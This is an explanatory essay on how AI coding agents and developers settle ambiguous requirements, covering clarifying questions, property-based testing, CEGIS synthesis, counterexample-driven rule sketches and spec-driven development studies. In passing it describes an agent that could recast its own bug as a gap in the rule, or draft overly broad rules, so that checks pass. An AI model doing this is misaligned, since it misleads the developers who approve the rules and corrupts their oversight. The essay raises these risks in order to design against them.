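Some questions have no useful answer. In one MBPP problem, TiCoder's top-ranked test for a function that counts zeros checked what it returned for an empty list. Of 80 different candidates, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignores crashes when it scores a test, so the test appeared to split the candidates fairly evenly. The benchmark's own solution also crashes on an empty list, so the simulated developer answered "undefined", which eliminated no candidates.

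In other cases an answer exists but the developer doesn't have it. On the events site, they may not know whether the payment company returns booking fees, but the agent could look that up in the company's documentation. Whoever runs the business should decide whether the site refunds the fee at its own expense. If the developer doesn't run the business, they would also be guessing.

### When all the candidates share an assumption

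Looking for disagreement misses an edge case when all the candidates handle it the same way. If all eight refund programs counted elapsed hours, they would agree on the clock-change case, its entropy would be zero and the developer would never see it.

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave three models programming tasks whose descriptions were deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each model write ten programs per task. On the MBPP versions, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. In 23% to 55% of tasks, all ten were wrong in the same way.

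This can happen even with unaltered tasks. One is to find the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests show that its author wanted the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in which GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct solutions from 36% to 51%. But in 23% of tasks the programs agreed on a wrong reading from the start, so the model never asked anything. That share rose to 37% after one question and 49% by the end of the conversations. In some tasks the programs disagreed at first but later settled on a wrong reading, partly because the questions covered only the differences the model had happened to produce. A developer who has answered several questions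 may therefore be too confident in the resulting program.

Generating more candidate programs helps, but slowly. If each new program has a 1% chance of using a different reading, it takes about 300 programs to have a 95% chance of seeing that reading at least once.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) describes a more direct method. The model first lists the points the request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs meant to differ only there and searches for an input on which they disagree. The person sees the input with both results and picks the result they want. For a function that computes a sphere's volume, the input might be a radius of −2, for which one program reports an error and the other returns −33.51. For the refund rule, the model would only need to list "clock changes" as an open point, without waiting for a candidate that happens to treat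 them differently.

Running the two programs matters because a model can identify the right ambiguity and then offer a case that doesn't test it. For example, a function that finds the smallest number in a list could reorder the list or leave it unchanged. A model might suggest the list 3, 1, 2 and check only the returned value, which is 1 either way. Mitsui's method rejects such a case automatically.

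Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one known undecided point. Claude Sonnet 5 found a case that isolated this point in 34 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so in 36. These are recent models, so the result is more relevant today than TiCoder's benchmark scores. But it comes from one independent researcher's own benchmark, no people answered the questions, and Mitsui did not compare the method with TiCoder.

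The same work suggests that developers can't rely on an agent's ordinary tests to reveal these choices. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for the 40 tasks. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished between the two readings, so a program could pass every test under either reading.

### Testing a general property

An agent can also find revealing cases with only one program, if it has something to check the program against. In property-based testing, this is a property, a statement that should hold for every input. For example, a customer's refund plus the amount the site keeps should equal what the customer paid. A testing tool generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property.

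Suppose the refund program rounds both halves up to the nearest penny. The tool might find the problem with an order of three tickets at £18.35 each, cancelled at 7:12 on the morning of the event. Half of £55.05 is £27.525, so the customer gets £27.53 and the site records that it kept £27.53, which adds up to a penny too much. The tool then shrinks the failure by trying simpler inputs and keeping the ones that still fail, until it reaches a single ticket that costs 1p. The developer can now see that neither the time nor the number of tickets matters, and that the rule doesn't specify who gets the odd penny.

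Programmers have had tools like this for decades, but thinking of good properties takes effort. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent built on Claude Code. The agent reads a piece of software and its documentation, infers what should always be true, and writes property tests for Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates the inputs. When a test fails, the agent considers whether the test is at fault, and if so revises it. If it decides the bug is real, it writes a report with a short script that reproduces the failure.

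The team ran the agent on 100 Python packages, and it produced 984 bug reports. Two of the authors checked a random sample of 50 reports from the 80% that a model had scored highest. They judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. The team sent five bugs to the packages' maintainers, who had merged three fixes by the time of the paper. One of the fixes was in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, where a function that should never return negative numbers sometimes did.

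The whole run cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. The paper puts the cost of a valid bug at $9.93, but this assumes that 56% of all 984 reports were valid, including the lowest-scoring fifth, which the sample left out. The figure also excludes the time people spend reading the reports. The two authors often disagreed before they discussed the sample (their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so deciding what counts as a bug was difficult.

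Some of the false alarms were questions about intent that only the maintainers could answer. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar, though they agreed that it was confusing. In another package, the agent reported that LookupDict didn't behave like a normal Python dictionary, but its maintainer had already explained that it wasn't supposed to. The agent had good reasons to be suspicious both times.

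Scoring the reports reduced false alarms. A model scored them with a guide revised using what the team had learned from the first review, and 18 of the 21 reports that received full marks were valid. Such a strict cut-off inevitably leaves some real bugs unread.

The agent is instructed to test only properties that the code, its documentation or its uses support. This avoids many false alarms, but it limits what the agent can find in code that another agent has just written. If the other agent guessed that it should count elapsed hours and said so in the comments, a property taken from those comments will only test whether the code matches that guess. The developer has to supply the property for the test to check what they intended.

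### Testing the specification itself

Developers can also use concrete cases to check a specification before writing the program. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, studied this with Alloy, a language for describing precisely which situations a system allows. They gave GPT-5 requirements in ordinary English, such as "only students can be enrolled in courses", and asked it to write cases that each requirement should allow and cases that it should forbid. A person can then write the formal version and run the cases to check that it allows and forbids the right ones.

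In one of their examples, many students who tried to formalise the enrolment rule wrote that no professor is enrolled in a course. They had assumed that professors can't be students, but in this system a person can be both, or neither. Two of GPT-5's cases, an enrolled student and an enrolled professor who isn't a student, don't reveal the mistake because they give the expected results under the incorrect rule. A person who is both a professor and a student would reveal it.

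GPT-5 wrote three allowed and three forbidden cases for each of 43 requirements, and 247 of the 258 cases (96%) were valid. The prompt included several examples of how to write cases in Alloy. Without examples, only 46% were valid, mostly because the model got Alloy's unusual syntax wrong.

The researchers then ran the model's cases on thousands of incorrect specifications written by students. The cases missed an average of 38% of the wrong specifications when each requirement had one allowed and one forbidden case, and 6% when it had five of each. These averages cover only the requirements for which every case was valid. A few varied cases therefore caught most mistakes, although the systems were small teaching examples.

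One failure involved the requirement "a professor cannot teach colleagues". In the official solution, colleagues are professors who teach a course together, but GPT-5 and many of the students took the word to mean any other professor. This misreading produced nine of the 14 cases that contradicted the official solutions across three runs. If a student and a model share a misreading, the student's specification will pass the model's cases. Cunha and Macedo regard the official reading as the reasonable one, but "colleagues" is ambiguous, so an agent should ask the person who wrote the requirement. It could show them two professors who share no courses, one of whom is enrolled in the other's class, and ask whether this is allowed.

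Experts also miss gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". An automated check showed that a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list.

### When there are too many questions

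A model can easily think of more open points. Mitsui had a model review 10 requirements three times each, and all 30 reviews mentioned the undecided point he had planted. But the typical review listed seven points, and only 17% of all the points concerned the planted one. Many of the others may have been real ambiguities, but a developer who has to read seven for every small function will soon start to skim.

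Ten independent yes/no choices produce 1,024 possible programs, but a developer can select one by answering ten well-chosen questions. Ten questions are still a lot for one feature, and if each answer is 90% reliable, the chance of getting all ten right is only 35%. A developer who is tired of answering will probably be less than 90% reliable.

Asking fewer questions requires judgement about which ones matter. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) measures this judgement with tasks that leave out information. On each turn, the model must either ask one question or return finished code. If a second model judges that the question matches a point on the benchmark's list, the first model gets the answer. According to Mitsui's summary, skill at writing code did not predict skill at asking questions, and models did much worse when a task had more ambiguous points.

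An assistant could also learn how a particular developer usually answers. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) is a benchmark for this, in which each simulated user resolves ambiguity the same way across sessions. Learning these habits could remove many repetitive questions. But a prediction based on old answers can be wrong, and the developer won't be asked when they would have answered differently. Someone who usually rounds in the customer's favour may not want to refund customers who have already attended the event.

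It seems sensible for the agent to ask first about cases where a wrong guess would cause serious problems or be hard to undo, and then about those that split the candidates most evenly. The agent can settle the rest itself, as long as it lists what it chose. Each question should show a small case with the competing results and allow "I don't know". No experiment has tested this combination on a real project. The same question can also come up again unless someone turns the answer into a lasting rule.

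## Counterexamples that change the written rule

A developer who answers a question about one customer's refund has settled that case, but the written rule may be as vague as before. Most work on this problem builds on an older technique, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which avoids the difficulty because its rule never changes and software does all the judging. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues introduced CEGIS in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (2006).

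### Finding a program by finding its mistakes

CEGIS looks for a program *P* that meets a condition φ on every possible input *x*. In the notation of lecture slides from the University of Washington, the problem is:

∃*P* ∀*x* φ(*x*, *P*(*x*))

In words, there is some program *P* such that, for every *x*, its output for *x* is acceptable. There are usually far too many inputs to try one by one, so CEGIS divides the work between a proposer and a checker:

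1. The loop starts with one random input.
2. The proposer finds a program that is right on every input collected so far. If there is no such program, the loop stops and reports failure.
3. The checker looks for an input on which this program breaks φ. If it can prove that there is none, the program is finished.
4. Otherwise, the checker adds the failing input, the counterexample, to the collection and the loop goes back to step 2.

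*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes step 3 as a search for an input that makes φ false. If the checker shows that no such input exists, φ holds for all inputs.

Suppose the events site has an old refund program that is correct but slow, and the developer wants a faster one that pays the same amounts. The new program is complete except for one blank, the minimum number of whole hours' notice that earns a full refund. The first input is a cancellation 40 hours ahead, which the old program refunds in full. The proposer tries 10 in the blank, which fits this case. The checker finds that with 23 hours' notice the new program pays in full and the old one pays half. The number must therefore be more than 23 and no more than 40, so the proposer tries 30. The checker then finds that with 24 hours' notice the old program pays in full and the new one doesn't. Only 24 fits all three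 cases, and with 24 in the blank the checker finds no input on which the programs differ.

Solar-Lezama's team worked in much the same way. A programmer wrote a partial program, which they called a sketch, and left blanks for the parts that were hard to get right. If the blanks hold *k* bits in total and the input has *m* bits, the problem becomes:

∃*c* ∈ {0,1}ᵏ ∀*x* ∈ {0,1}ᵐ *Spec*(*x*) = *Sketch*(*x*, *c*)

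Here *c* is the content of the blanks and *Spec* is a simple, slow program that defines the right answers. The proposer and the checker are both SAT solvers, tools that look for values that make a logical formula true. In the team's largest test, the blanks were lookup tables for the AES encryption standard, totalling 32,768 bits. The loop ran 655 times in about an hour, and the finished code was less than 10% slower than a version experts had optimised by hand. Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík later extended the method to concurrent programs in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*.

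### What the loop guarantees

If the loop ends with a program, that program is correct for every input the checker covers. For the programs in the 2006 paper, which always finish and take inputs of limited size, the loop must also end eventually, because each counterexample is new and there are only 2ᵐ possible inputs of m bits. With 32 bits, that is over four billion inputs, so this guarantee alone doesn't ensure that the loop ends in a practical amount of time.

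In practice the loop usually needs far fewer. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, explains this with the empirical hypothesis that a few inputs, covering the common case and the corner cases, are normally enough to determine the program. For example, code that removes an item from a linked list can go wrong at the head, at the tail or when the list has only one item, and a program that handles all of these probably works for the rest.

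He also gives examples where the hypothesis fails. One program added two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that started empty. Each input revealed only one entry, so the loop had to go through every possible input. If a blank can hold a number of any size, the loop may never finish.

Business rules can resemble either example. Two well-chosen cases are enough to determine a single deadline. But if 50 organisers had unrelated refund policies, the developer would have to decide at least 50 cases, because one organiser's policy can't be inferred from another's.

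Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, connect this to a quantity called the teaching dimension. This is the number of labelled examples a teacher needs, for the hardest program in a set, to rule out all the others. For the refund deadline it is two, one on each side of the boundary. They prove that the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples CEGIS needs to find an arbitrary program in a finite set. (A lucky guess can still get there sooner.)

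Jha and Seshia allow a human to act as the checker, but they assume that the checker answers every query correctly. The loop also takes φ as given, so if φ is wrong, CEGIS will produce a program with the same error and a proof that the program satisfies φ.

### Language models as proposers

A language model can be the proposer. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics for planning puzzles such as Sokoban. A heuristic estimates how far a position is from the goal. Each one had to ensure that a simple search that always moves to a position with a lower estimate would never get stuck. When a heuristic failed, the model received the position where the search got stuck and the estimate for every possible next move.

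The model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per run. The best earlier method always generated 25 heuristics and kept the one with the highest score, which gave the model no information about why the others had failed. The checker covered only a set of training puzzles and passed a puzzle if it found no fault within 30 seconds, so passing the checker is weaker than a proof for every *x*. The heuristics still met the condition on virtually all of the test puzzles, which were generally much larger.

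A SAT solver has to fit every case collected so far, but a language model can fix the newest case while breaking an old one. Pereira and colleagues gave the model all its earlier attempts and their failures, and tested each new heuristic on the training puzzles again. Anyone who uses an agent as the proposer needs to do something similar.

They could also write their condition down exactly, which is often the hard part. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that software that lets one user read another's record is faulty only if some policy forbids it, and the code doesn't contain that policy. Their system turns written requirements into access rules in the Cedar language. It first builds a target that specifies what the final rules must allow and deny. A reviewer approves the pieces of the target one at a time, each shown in plain English next to the sentence it came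 from. A model then writes the rules, and a formal checker returns counterexamples until the rules meet the target. The model can't change the target to make its rules pass.

In the main example, a musician lets band members download her new album. If the system recorded only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band could download it. The reviewer has to catch this error, because later checks would use the same mistaken definition of a band member.

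On 200 cases with a separately prepared reference policy, AutoCedar's rules were equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. The checker is no help with a case where the reviewer approved the wrong target. When a reviewer finds such a mistake later, they review only the affected parts again, and the model writes a fresh set of rules from the corrected record. (The reviewer can also be another language model, in which case nobody has confirmed what the requirements were supposed to mean.)

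### When a person has to judge the case

The developer of the events site has one sentence about refunds and no formal target. They can decide what the customer should get for a particular cancellation, but not for every possible one. If they do the checker's job, the loop ends when nobody has found another failing case, even though many may remain. The developer will also sometimes give a wrong answer, while Jha and Seshia's theory assumes every answer is correct.

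Unlike a formal checker, a person can give a reason, such as "She cancelled before we moved the event", from which the agent can learn which facts mattered. A person can also look at a case and realise that the rule itself is wrong, which CEGIS has no step for.

One method adds that step by keeping the rules the program must follow in a sketch, though not the kind Solar-Lezama uses. This sketch is a partial, editable statement of the rules, mostly in ordinary prose, with some parts deliberately left open. An agent writes code from it. Where a rule depends on reading free text, such as a customer's note, the agent writes a prompt for a language model instead. The team keeps the sketch but expects to replace the code and prompts.

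When a case comes up, a reviewer compares the program's output with the sketch. The reviewer can be an expert in the subject or a capable model. What happens next depends on what they find:

- If the output follows the sketch and looks right, the team notes that the program covers this case and moves on.
- If the sketch already gives the right answer and the program gave a different one, the code has failed. The agent repairs the code and leaves the rule alone.
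- If the sketch has no rule for the case, or has a rule that gives the wrong answer, the rule has failed. The agent can't settle this, so it goes to the operator, the person with authority to change the rules.

If the events site's program pays a full refund to someone who cancels an hour before the start, it has a bug. The rule is clear, so the developer doesn't need to decide anything.

The two kinds of failure are easy to confuse because both begin with a wrong refund. If the agent treats a failure of the rule as a bug, it patches the code but leaves the sketch wrong, so the mistake can return the next time someone generates the code from the sketch. Treating its own bug as a gap in the rule may be worse, because the agent can then propose a new rule under which the bug was correct behaviour. The method therefore requires the reviewer to judge the output against the existing sketch before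 anyone suggests changing the sketch.

When a rule has failed, the operator approves the corrected output and the minimum general rule that the case justifies. A model can draft the rule's wording, but the wording has no authority until the operator accepts it. The agent then revises the sketch and the code together. It sees this failure and the current files but not the other saved cases, so it can't copy their answers into the program. Its instructions list what the change must preserve, including existing rules, open questions and the conventions of the codebase. If the instructions conflict or don't clearly permit a change, the agent leaves the files unchanged and asks. If an approved case leaves the sketch unchanged, someone has probably misclassified it.

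### Checking the repair and saving the case

After each repair, two automatic checks run on the new case and on a set of older ones. The replay check applies the program's output and tests whether it resolves the problem in the data. For a £40 ticket, it might confirm that the site has closed the booking and that the refund and the amount the site keeps add up to £40. A £20 refund would pass this check even if the customer should have got the full £40 back. The second check compares the output with the answer the operator approved, so it would reject the £20 refund.

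A person or a capable model then reviews the same outputs against the sketch. This can catch a violation that nobody thought to test for, although the reviewer can misread the sketch or have the same blind spot as the program. The next case stays hidden until the outputs pass all the automatic checks and the review.

The method uses two collections of cases. The archive holds every counterexample the operator has approved, with the reason and the resulting change to the sketch. The regression set is a smaller selection that every later version of the program must handle correctly. A case belongs in it if it would expose a mistake that no other saved case would. This keeps the tests quick to run without losing the history of the rules.

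Occasionally, the team throws away the code and prompts and has the agent rebuild them from the sketch and the codebase's conventions. The rebuilt program has to pass the same checks. If the agent can't do this without reading the archive, the sketch is missing some of the lessons.

### The refund rule when an event moves

Suppose the agent never asked the developer about rescheduled events. An event is due to start at 18:00 on Saturday, and a customer with a £40 ticket cancels at noon on Friday, 30 hours ahead. At 15:00 that day, the organiser moves the start to 10:00 on Saturday. The site calculates refunds overnight from the start time in its database, which is now only 22 hours after she cancelled, so it pays her £20 and she complains.

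The developer agrees that she should get £40. The program didn't break the written rule, since the rule gives a full refund for cancelling "at least 24 hours before the start" and doesn't specify which start. The developer therefore needs to change the rule.

An agent that only has to get this case right could easily add a line that refunds this booking in full, reduce the limit from 24 hours to 22, or refund everyone in full whenever an event has moved. Any of these would give the customer her £40.

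Two other rules are also sensible. The site could use the start time that customers saw when they cancelled, or whichever start time is better for the customer. Both rules give £40 in the complaint, so the agent needs a different case to choose between them. It can ask about an event that moves later instead of earlier. Another customer with a £40 ticket cancels 20 hours before the start, and that evening the organiser postpones the event by a day, which puts the cancellation 44 hours before the new start. The developer decides that this customer knew they were cancelling late and should get £20.

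The table shows what each version of the program would pay in these two cases and in an ordinary one where the event never moved.

| Version | Moved earlier (should be £40) | Never moved, 23 hours' notice (should be £20) | Moved later (should be £20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | £20, wrong | £20 | £40, wrong |
| Exception for this booking | £40 | £20 | £40, wrong |
| Limit of 22 hours | £40 | £40, wrong | £40, wrong |
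| Full refund if the event has moved | £40 | £20 | £40, wrong |
| Better of the two start times | £40 | £20 | £40, wrong |
| Start time shown when the customer cancelled | £40 | £20 | £20 |

The developer approves the last version, and the rule in the sketch becomes "full refund if cancelled at least 24 hours before the start time shown when the customer cancelled, otherwise half". The agent may also have to change the database, which overwrites the old start time whenever an organiser moves an event.

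The archive keeps a record of each case about a moved event. The record of the complaint contains the price, the three times, the approved refund of £40, the tempting wrong answer of £20 and the reason for choosing £40. It also names the person who approved the change and the resulting version of the sketch. All three cases in the table go into the regression set, so any of the other five versions would fail if an agent tried it later.

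The complaint came from someone who had already cancelled, so it doesn't settle what should happen to a customer who still had a ticket at 15:00 on Friday. That customer was only 19 hours from the new start and could no longer get a full refund, however quickly they cancelled. The developer may well want to make an exception for them, so the agent should add this to the sketch as an undecided point and ask about it soon.

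### A test with invented cats

The method's developers tested it on CatSynth, a made-up application that recommends cat breeds. In one case, an owner with mild allergies wanted a large, fluffy, affectionate cat. The program recommended a Persian, which passed the replay check because it matched all three preferences. The approved answer was a Siberian, which also matched them and, in the invented data, suited people with allergies. The resulting rule was that the program must apply hard restrictions before ranking breeds by preference. In another case, the owner's allergy status was unknown. The program treated this as no allergy and again recommended a Persian, but the approved behaviour was to recommend nothing and refer the case to a person.

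The team fixed 14 candidate cases and their right answers before the run, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. Eight of the 14 exposed a missing or mistaken rule and became counterexamples. The team then compared three ways of carrying the lessons forward, using these eight cases and another 21 that the agent had never seen:

| Variant | What the agent worked from | Accepted cases passed | Withheld cases passed |
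|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-all | The original sketch and the accepted cases | 8 of 8 | 14 of 21 |
| Evolved-sketch rebuild | The revised sketch, with no old code | 8 of 8 | 17 of 21 |
| Retained Sketch-CE | The revised sketch and the existing code, repaired case by case | 8 of 8 | 16 of 21 |

All three variants passed every saved case and then failed between four and seven new ones, so passing a regression set is much weaker evidence than it may appear. The revised sketch did better than the raw examples, which suggests that general rules carry over to new cases better than past decisions do. But the gap is only three cases, and even if the rebuilt program passed everything that replay-all passed and three more, chance alone would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

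An earlier run without the review against the sketch put the variants in the same order, with slightly higher scores of 15, 19 and 18. So the review didn't obviously improve the programs, though it is hard to tell from one run of each. In that earlier run, keeping the old code meant less work for the agent but produced the longest program, at 298 lines compared with 228 for the rebuild.

The team also tried giving the model the complete rules at the start. After four calls to the model, the resulting program passed all 21 withheld cases. A developer who already knows all the rules should write them down, because the loop is for rules that people discover as they go.

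This is weak evidence for the method. The comparison used one model, one order of cases and synthetic data, and the method's inventors ran it themselves. They had written the right answers in advance, so the comparison didn't test what happens when a developer isn't sure what the answer should be. They also didn't measure whether the operator understood the program better at the end.

### Rules that go too far

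Software can safely generalise from a counterexample if it only has to rule things out. The synthesis tool in *Efficient Synthesis of Symbolic Distributed Protocols by Sketching* (2024) uses each failure to discard other untested candidates, but only those guaranteed to fail in the same way. A new refund rule is riskier because it decides what happens to customers nobody has considered yet.

An agent can make a rule too broad while appearing helpful. Given the complaint about the moved event, it might write that customers get a full refund "whenever the organiser changes the event". This sounds fair and fixes the complaint, but it would also give a full refund to someone who cancelled ten minutes before the start of an event that had only moved by 15 minutes or changed rooms.

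In CatSynth, one approved case established that if an owner's note mentions frequent travel, the program should attach an "avoid needy cats" tag. The case didn't specify what the tag should do, but some of the agent's drafts let it affect the ranking before any case had authorised this. Those drafts were rejected in the review against the sketch. The automatic checks could easily have missed the problem, since they compare only the fields somebody chose to check.

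A rule can also be too narrow, like the exception for a single booking. That mistake is usually easier to find, because the next customer in the same position will complain. People who receive too much rarely complain, so an overly generous rule can stay in place for months before anyone looks at the accounts.

The agent could reduce the risk by running the old and new versions on last year's cancellations and listing every refund that would change. If the developer expected a handful of changes and sees 300, the rule probably covers more than they meant. This takes little work when the records exist, but it can't test situations that have never come up.

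### Approvals given without thought

The method relies on an operator who considers each rule before approving it, and someone with a long queue may not. A careless approval does more damage here than it would for a single refund, because the wrong answer goes into the regression set and the tests then reject any program that gets the case right. An agent that later finds the correct behaviour will see a failing test and change the program back to the wrong behaviour.

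Suppose the agent had responded to the complaint by proposing to clarify the rule as "at least 24 hours before the current start time". This wording is precise and matches what the program already does, and all the existing tests would pass. A developer in a hurry might well approve it, which would make the customer's £20 refund official policy.

The developer would be less likely to approve the proposal without thinking it through if it included the customer's case. She cancelled 30 hours ahead, and under the new wording she gets £20 instead of £40. If they approve it and later regret it, the archive shows which wording and tests came from that decision, so the developer can withdraw both together.

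## Plans, specifications and other texts that stand between intent and code

The developer of the events site approved a rule about moved events but may never read the code that applies it. If so, they rely on the sentence in the sketch to know what the program does. Other developers rely on a plan, a specification or a diagram. These are all intermediate representations, meaning texts or drawings that a person or an agent produces for people to read, as a step between the intent and the finished code.

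A developer who reads one of these texts instead of the code needs to know whether the text matches what they want and whether the code matches the text. Either can be true without the other. If the rule said "24 hours before the current start time", a program could follow it exactly and the customer who complained would still get £20. She would also get £20 if the rule were worded correctly but the agent's code looked up the current start time anyway. Only a person can settle whether the text matches the intent, but software can often check the code against the text if the text is precise enough.

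### Five kinds of text

| Text | Length compared with the code | What it leaves out | What checks the code against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Usually much shorter | Whatever the agent decides while carrying it out | Usually only the developer, by eye |
| Prose specification | Much shorter | Cases the writer didn't think of, and often the reasons for choices | Tests, which an agent usually writes, and sometimes another agent's review |
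| Formal specification | Shorter for complicated algorithms, longer for simple functions | Usually speed, memory use and reasons | A verifier, which can prove that they agree |
| Diagram | Often a single page | Exact conditions and amounts | Nothing, unless a tool draws it from the code |
| Prose interleaved with code | Longer, because it includes the code | Any reasons the author didn't write down | Nothing for ordinary prose |

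A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so it is a poor record of what the agent did, though developers often trust it as one.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) gives figures from 18 student projects that allow a rough comparison between prose specifications and code. Leaving out generated code that the programs never used, the average project had about 14,500 words of specification for 21,000 lines of code. Someone could read the specifications in about an hour, far less time than the code would take.

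Reading a formal specification instead of the code doesn't always mean reading less. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts every third item in a list and leaves the others where they are. A Python programmer can write this in about three lines, but the formal specification takes over a dozen. It requires the output to contain the same items as the input, every third item to be in order, and the rest to stay in place. It doesn't describe how to sort, so it would be the same length even if the program used a much more complicated method.

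A diagram of the refund feature might show the cancellation page, a refund calculator and the payment company, with arrows between them. A developer could see at a glance that no staff member confirms the refund. But the diagram would fit all eight candidate refund programs from the clock-change example, because it doesn't show how the calculator counts 24 hours.

In 1984 the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced literate programming, in which prose and code are interleaved in one file. One tool turns the file into a readable document, and another extracts the program. Readers get the explanation next to the code it concerns, but they have more to read than the code alone, and the prose can go out of date without breaking the program.

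### Spec-driven development in practice

In spec-driven development, the developer and the agent write a prose specification first, usually followed by a plan and a list of tasks, and the agent then codes from these documents. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec support this workflow. They are meant to keep the intent in a file that colleagues and later agents can read, since a chat session's contents are easily lost.

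Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Almost all the files date from 2025 or later. One automatic app generator accounts for 13,749 of the repositories, so the total overstates how many teams have adopted spec-driven development. The researchers studied 266 active and popular repositories more closely, analysed Reddit discussions, and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built specification tools.

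The toolmakers mostly advised describing what to build but not how, and most users did not follow this advice. A language model classified a sample of 1,000 specifications from the selected repositories and labelled 77.6% as containing implementation detail. Most of those named specific classes, functions, data structures, file paths or library versions.

Users added detail where they thought the agent was weak, or where it could not know something, such as how an internal system reports errors. But details such as class names and file paths change when someone reorganises the code, even if its behaviour stays the same. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the content of the files that a detailed specification will probably go out of date sooner, but they did not measure this.

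### When the code and the specification disagree

Suppose the refund specification sets a limit of 24 hours but the code uses a different number. If the agent wrote 22 by mistake, Agarwal and colleagues would call this implementation drift, and the code should be corrected. If the developer later changed the limit to 48 hours and nobody updated the specification, they would call it spec decay, and the specification should be corrected. An automatic check can detect that the two disagree but not which one is wrong.

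Most of the practitioners had seen code and specifications diverge. As one put it, "the code part will be mutated, and the spec will be left alone". Agarwal and colleagues say that change counts from the 266 repositories cannot show whether specifications fell out of date. Although 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded change, OpenSpec moves the file for each completed change into an archive, which cuts it off from its earlier history, and some files may never have needed an update.

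People wrote specifications mainly for new features and often skipped them for bugs, small changes and urgent fixes, so specifications are likely to become somewhat outdated. The change to the refund rule after the complaint is a small fix that many developers would request in a prompt, leaving the old rule in the specification.

Old documents can also mislead agents. Some teams keep one specification and update it, some write a new document for each change, and a few throw the specification away when the code is finished. OpenSpec keeps both a current description and an archive of changes, and in the selected repositories the archived files outnumbered the current ones by about three to one. An agent that searches such an archive for "refund" could find the abandoned rule along with the current one. The archived files mostly describe what changed without explaining why, so they may not help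 the agent or a new developer understand the decision.

Several tools try to prevent drift while the agent is working. OpenSpec has a command that compares the finished code with the specification for that change, but one toolmaker said such a command worked only about half the time. Agarwal and colleagues did not establish whether any of the tools check for decay later.

### The cost of reading specifications

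Most of the tool users that Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of specifications or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where several people reviewed specifications together. In the public repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on specific lines. The repositories contain little evidence of human review, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere.

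Reading only part of a specification can be sensible, since much of it may be background for the agent. But this is risky because one agent often writes the specification, the code and the tests. If it misreads "the start" as the current start time, all three will contain the same mistake, every test will pass, and the developer will have to notice the mistake in the specification. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished software must meet. Most of the participants who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem. This is only an association, and the study didn't count defects.

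A team on Reddit compared spec-driven development with direct prompting. Spec-driven development took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), and the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." Most practitioners found that agents worked more reliably from specifications, but they couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same period.

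Another possibility is that much of the benefit comes from making the developer work out what they want. If so, writing a specification would help even if the agent never saw it. Agarwal and colleagues propose testing this by comparing tasks where the agent receives the specification, tasks where the developer writes one but withholds it, and tasks without one. If the withheld specifications help, a few lines written by the developer might do as much good as a long document written by the agent.

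Some evidence links better specifications to fewer bug fixes. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications, plans and task lists in 114 repositories on ten qualities, such as clarity, completeness and consistency. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of recorded changes in the top-scoring third of repositories and 20.4% in the bottom third. However, the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with three in the bottom third, so those projects may have been better organised in many other ways. Results for the density of bugs in the code were mixed.

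### Student projects with agent-written specifications

The student projects show what can happen when people have to produce specifications but don't have to write them themselves. Pairs of students on an elective course had one week, from 29 September to 6 October 2026, to build an application of at least 100,000 lines of code with agents. Each part needed a dated specification before any of its code existed.

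Pinto and colleagues found 277 specifications in the 18 projects. Agents had committed (saved to the project's history) 191 of them, or 69%. Of the remaining 86, the students declared three as handwritten and did not declare who wrote the other 83, some of which also came from agents. One prompt for a specification was just "you can write the spec".

The specifications committed by agents looked more thorough. Of these, 91% listed acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of those not declared as agent commits, and their median length was 677 words, compared with 197. A complete-looking specification is therefore poor evidence that anyone has thought about the design. Only 33% of the students who answered a survey felt the specification was truly theirs, and 48% agreed it described the system they wanted.

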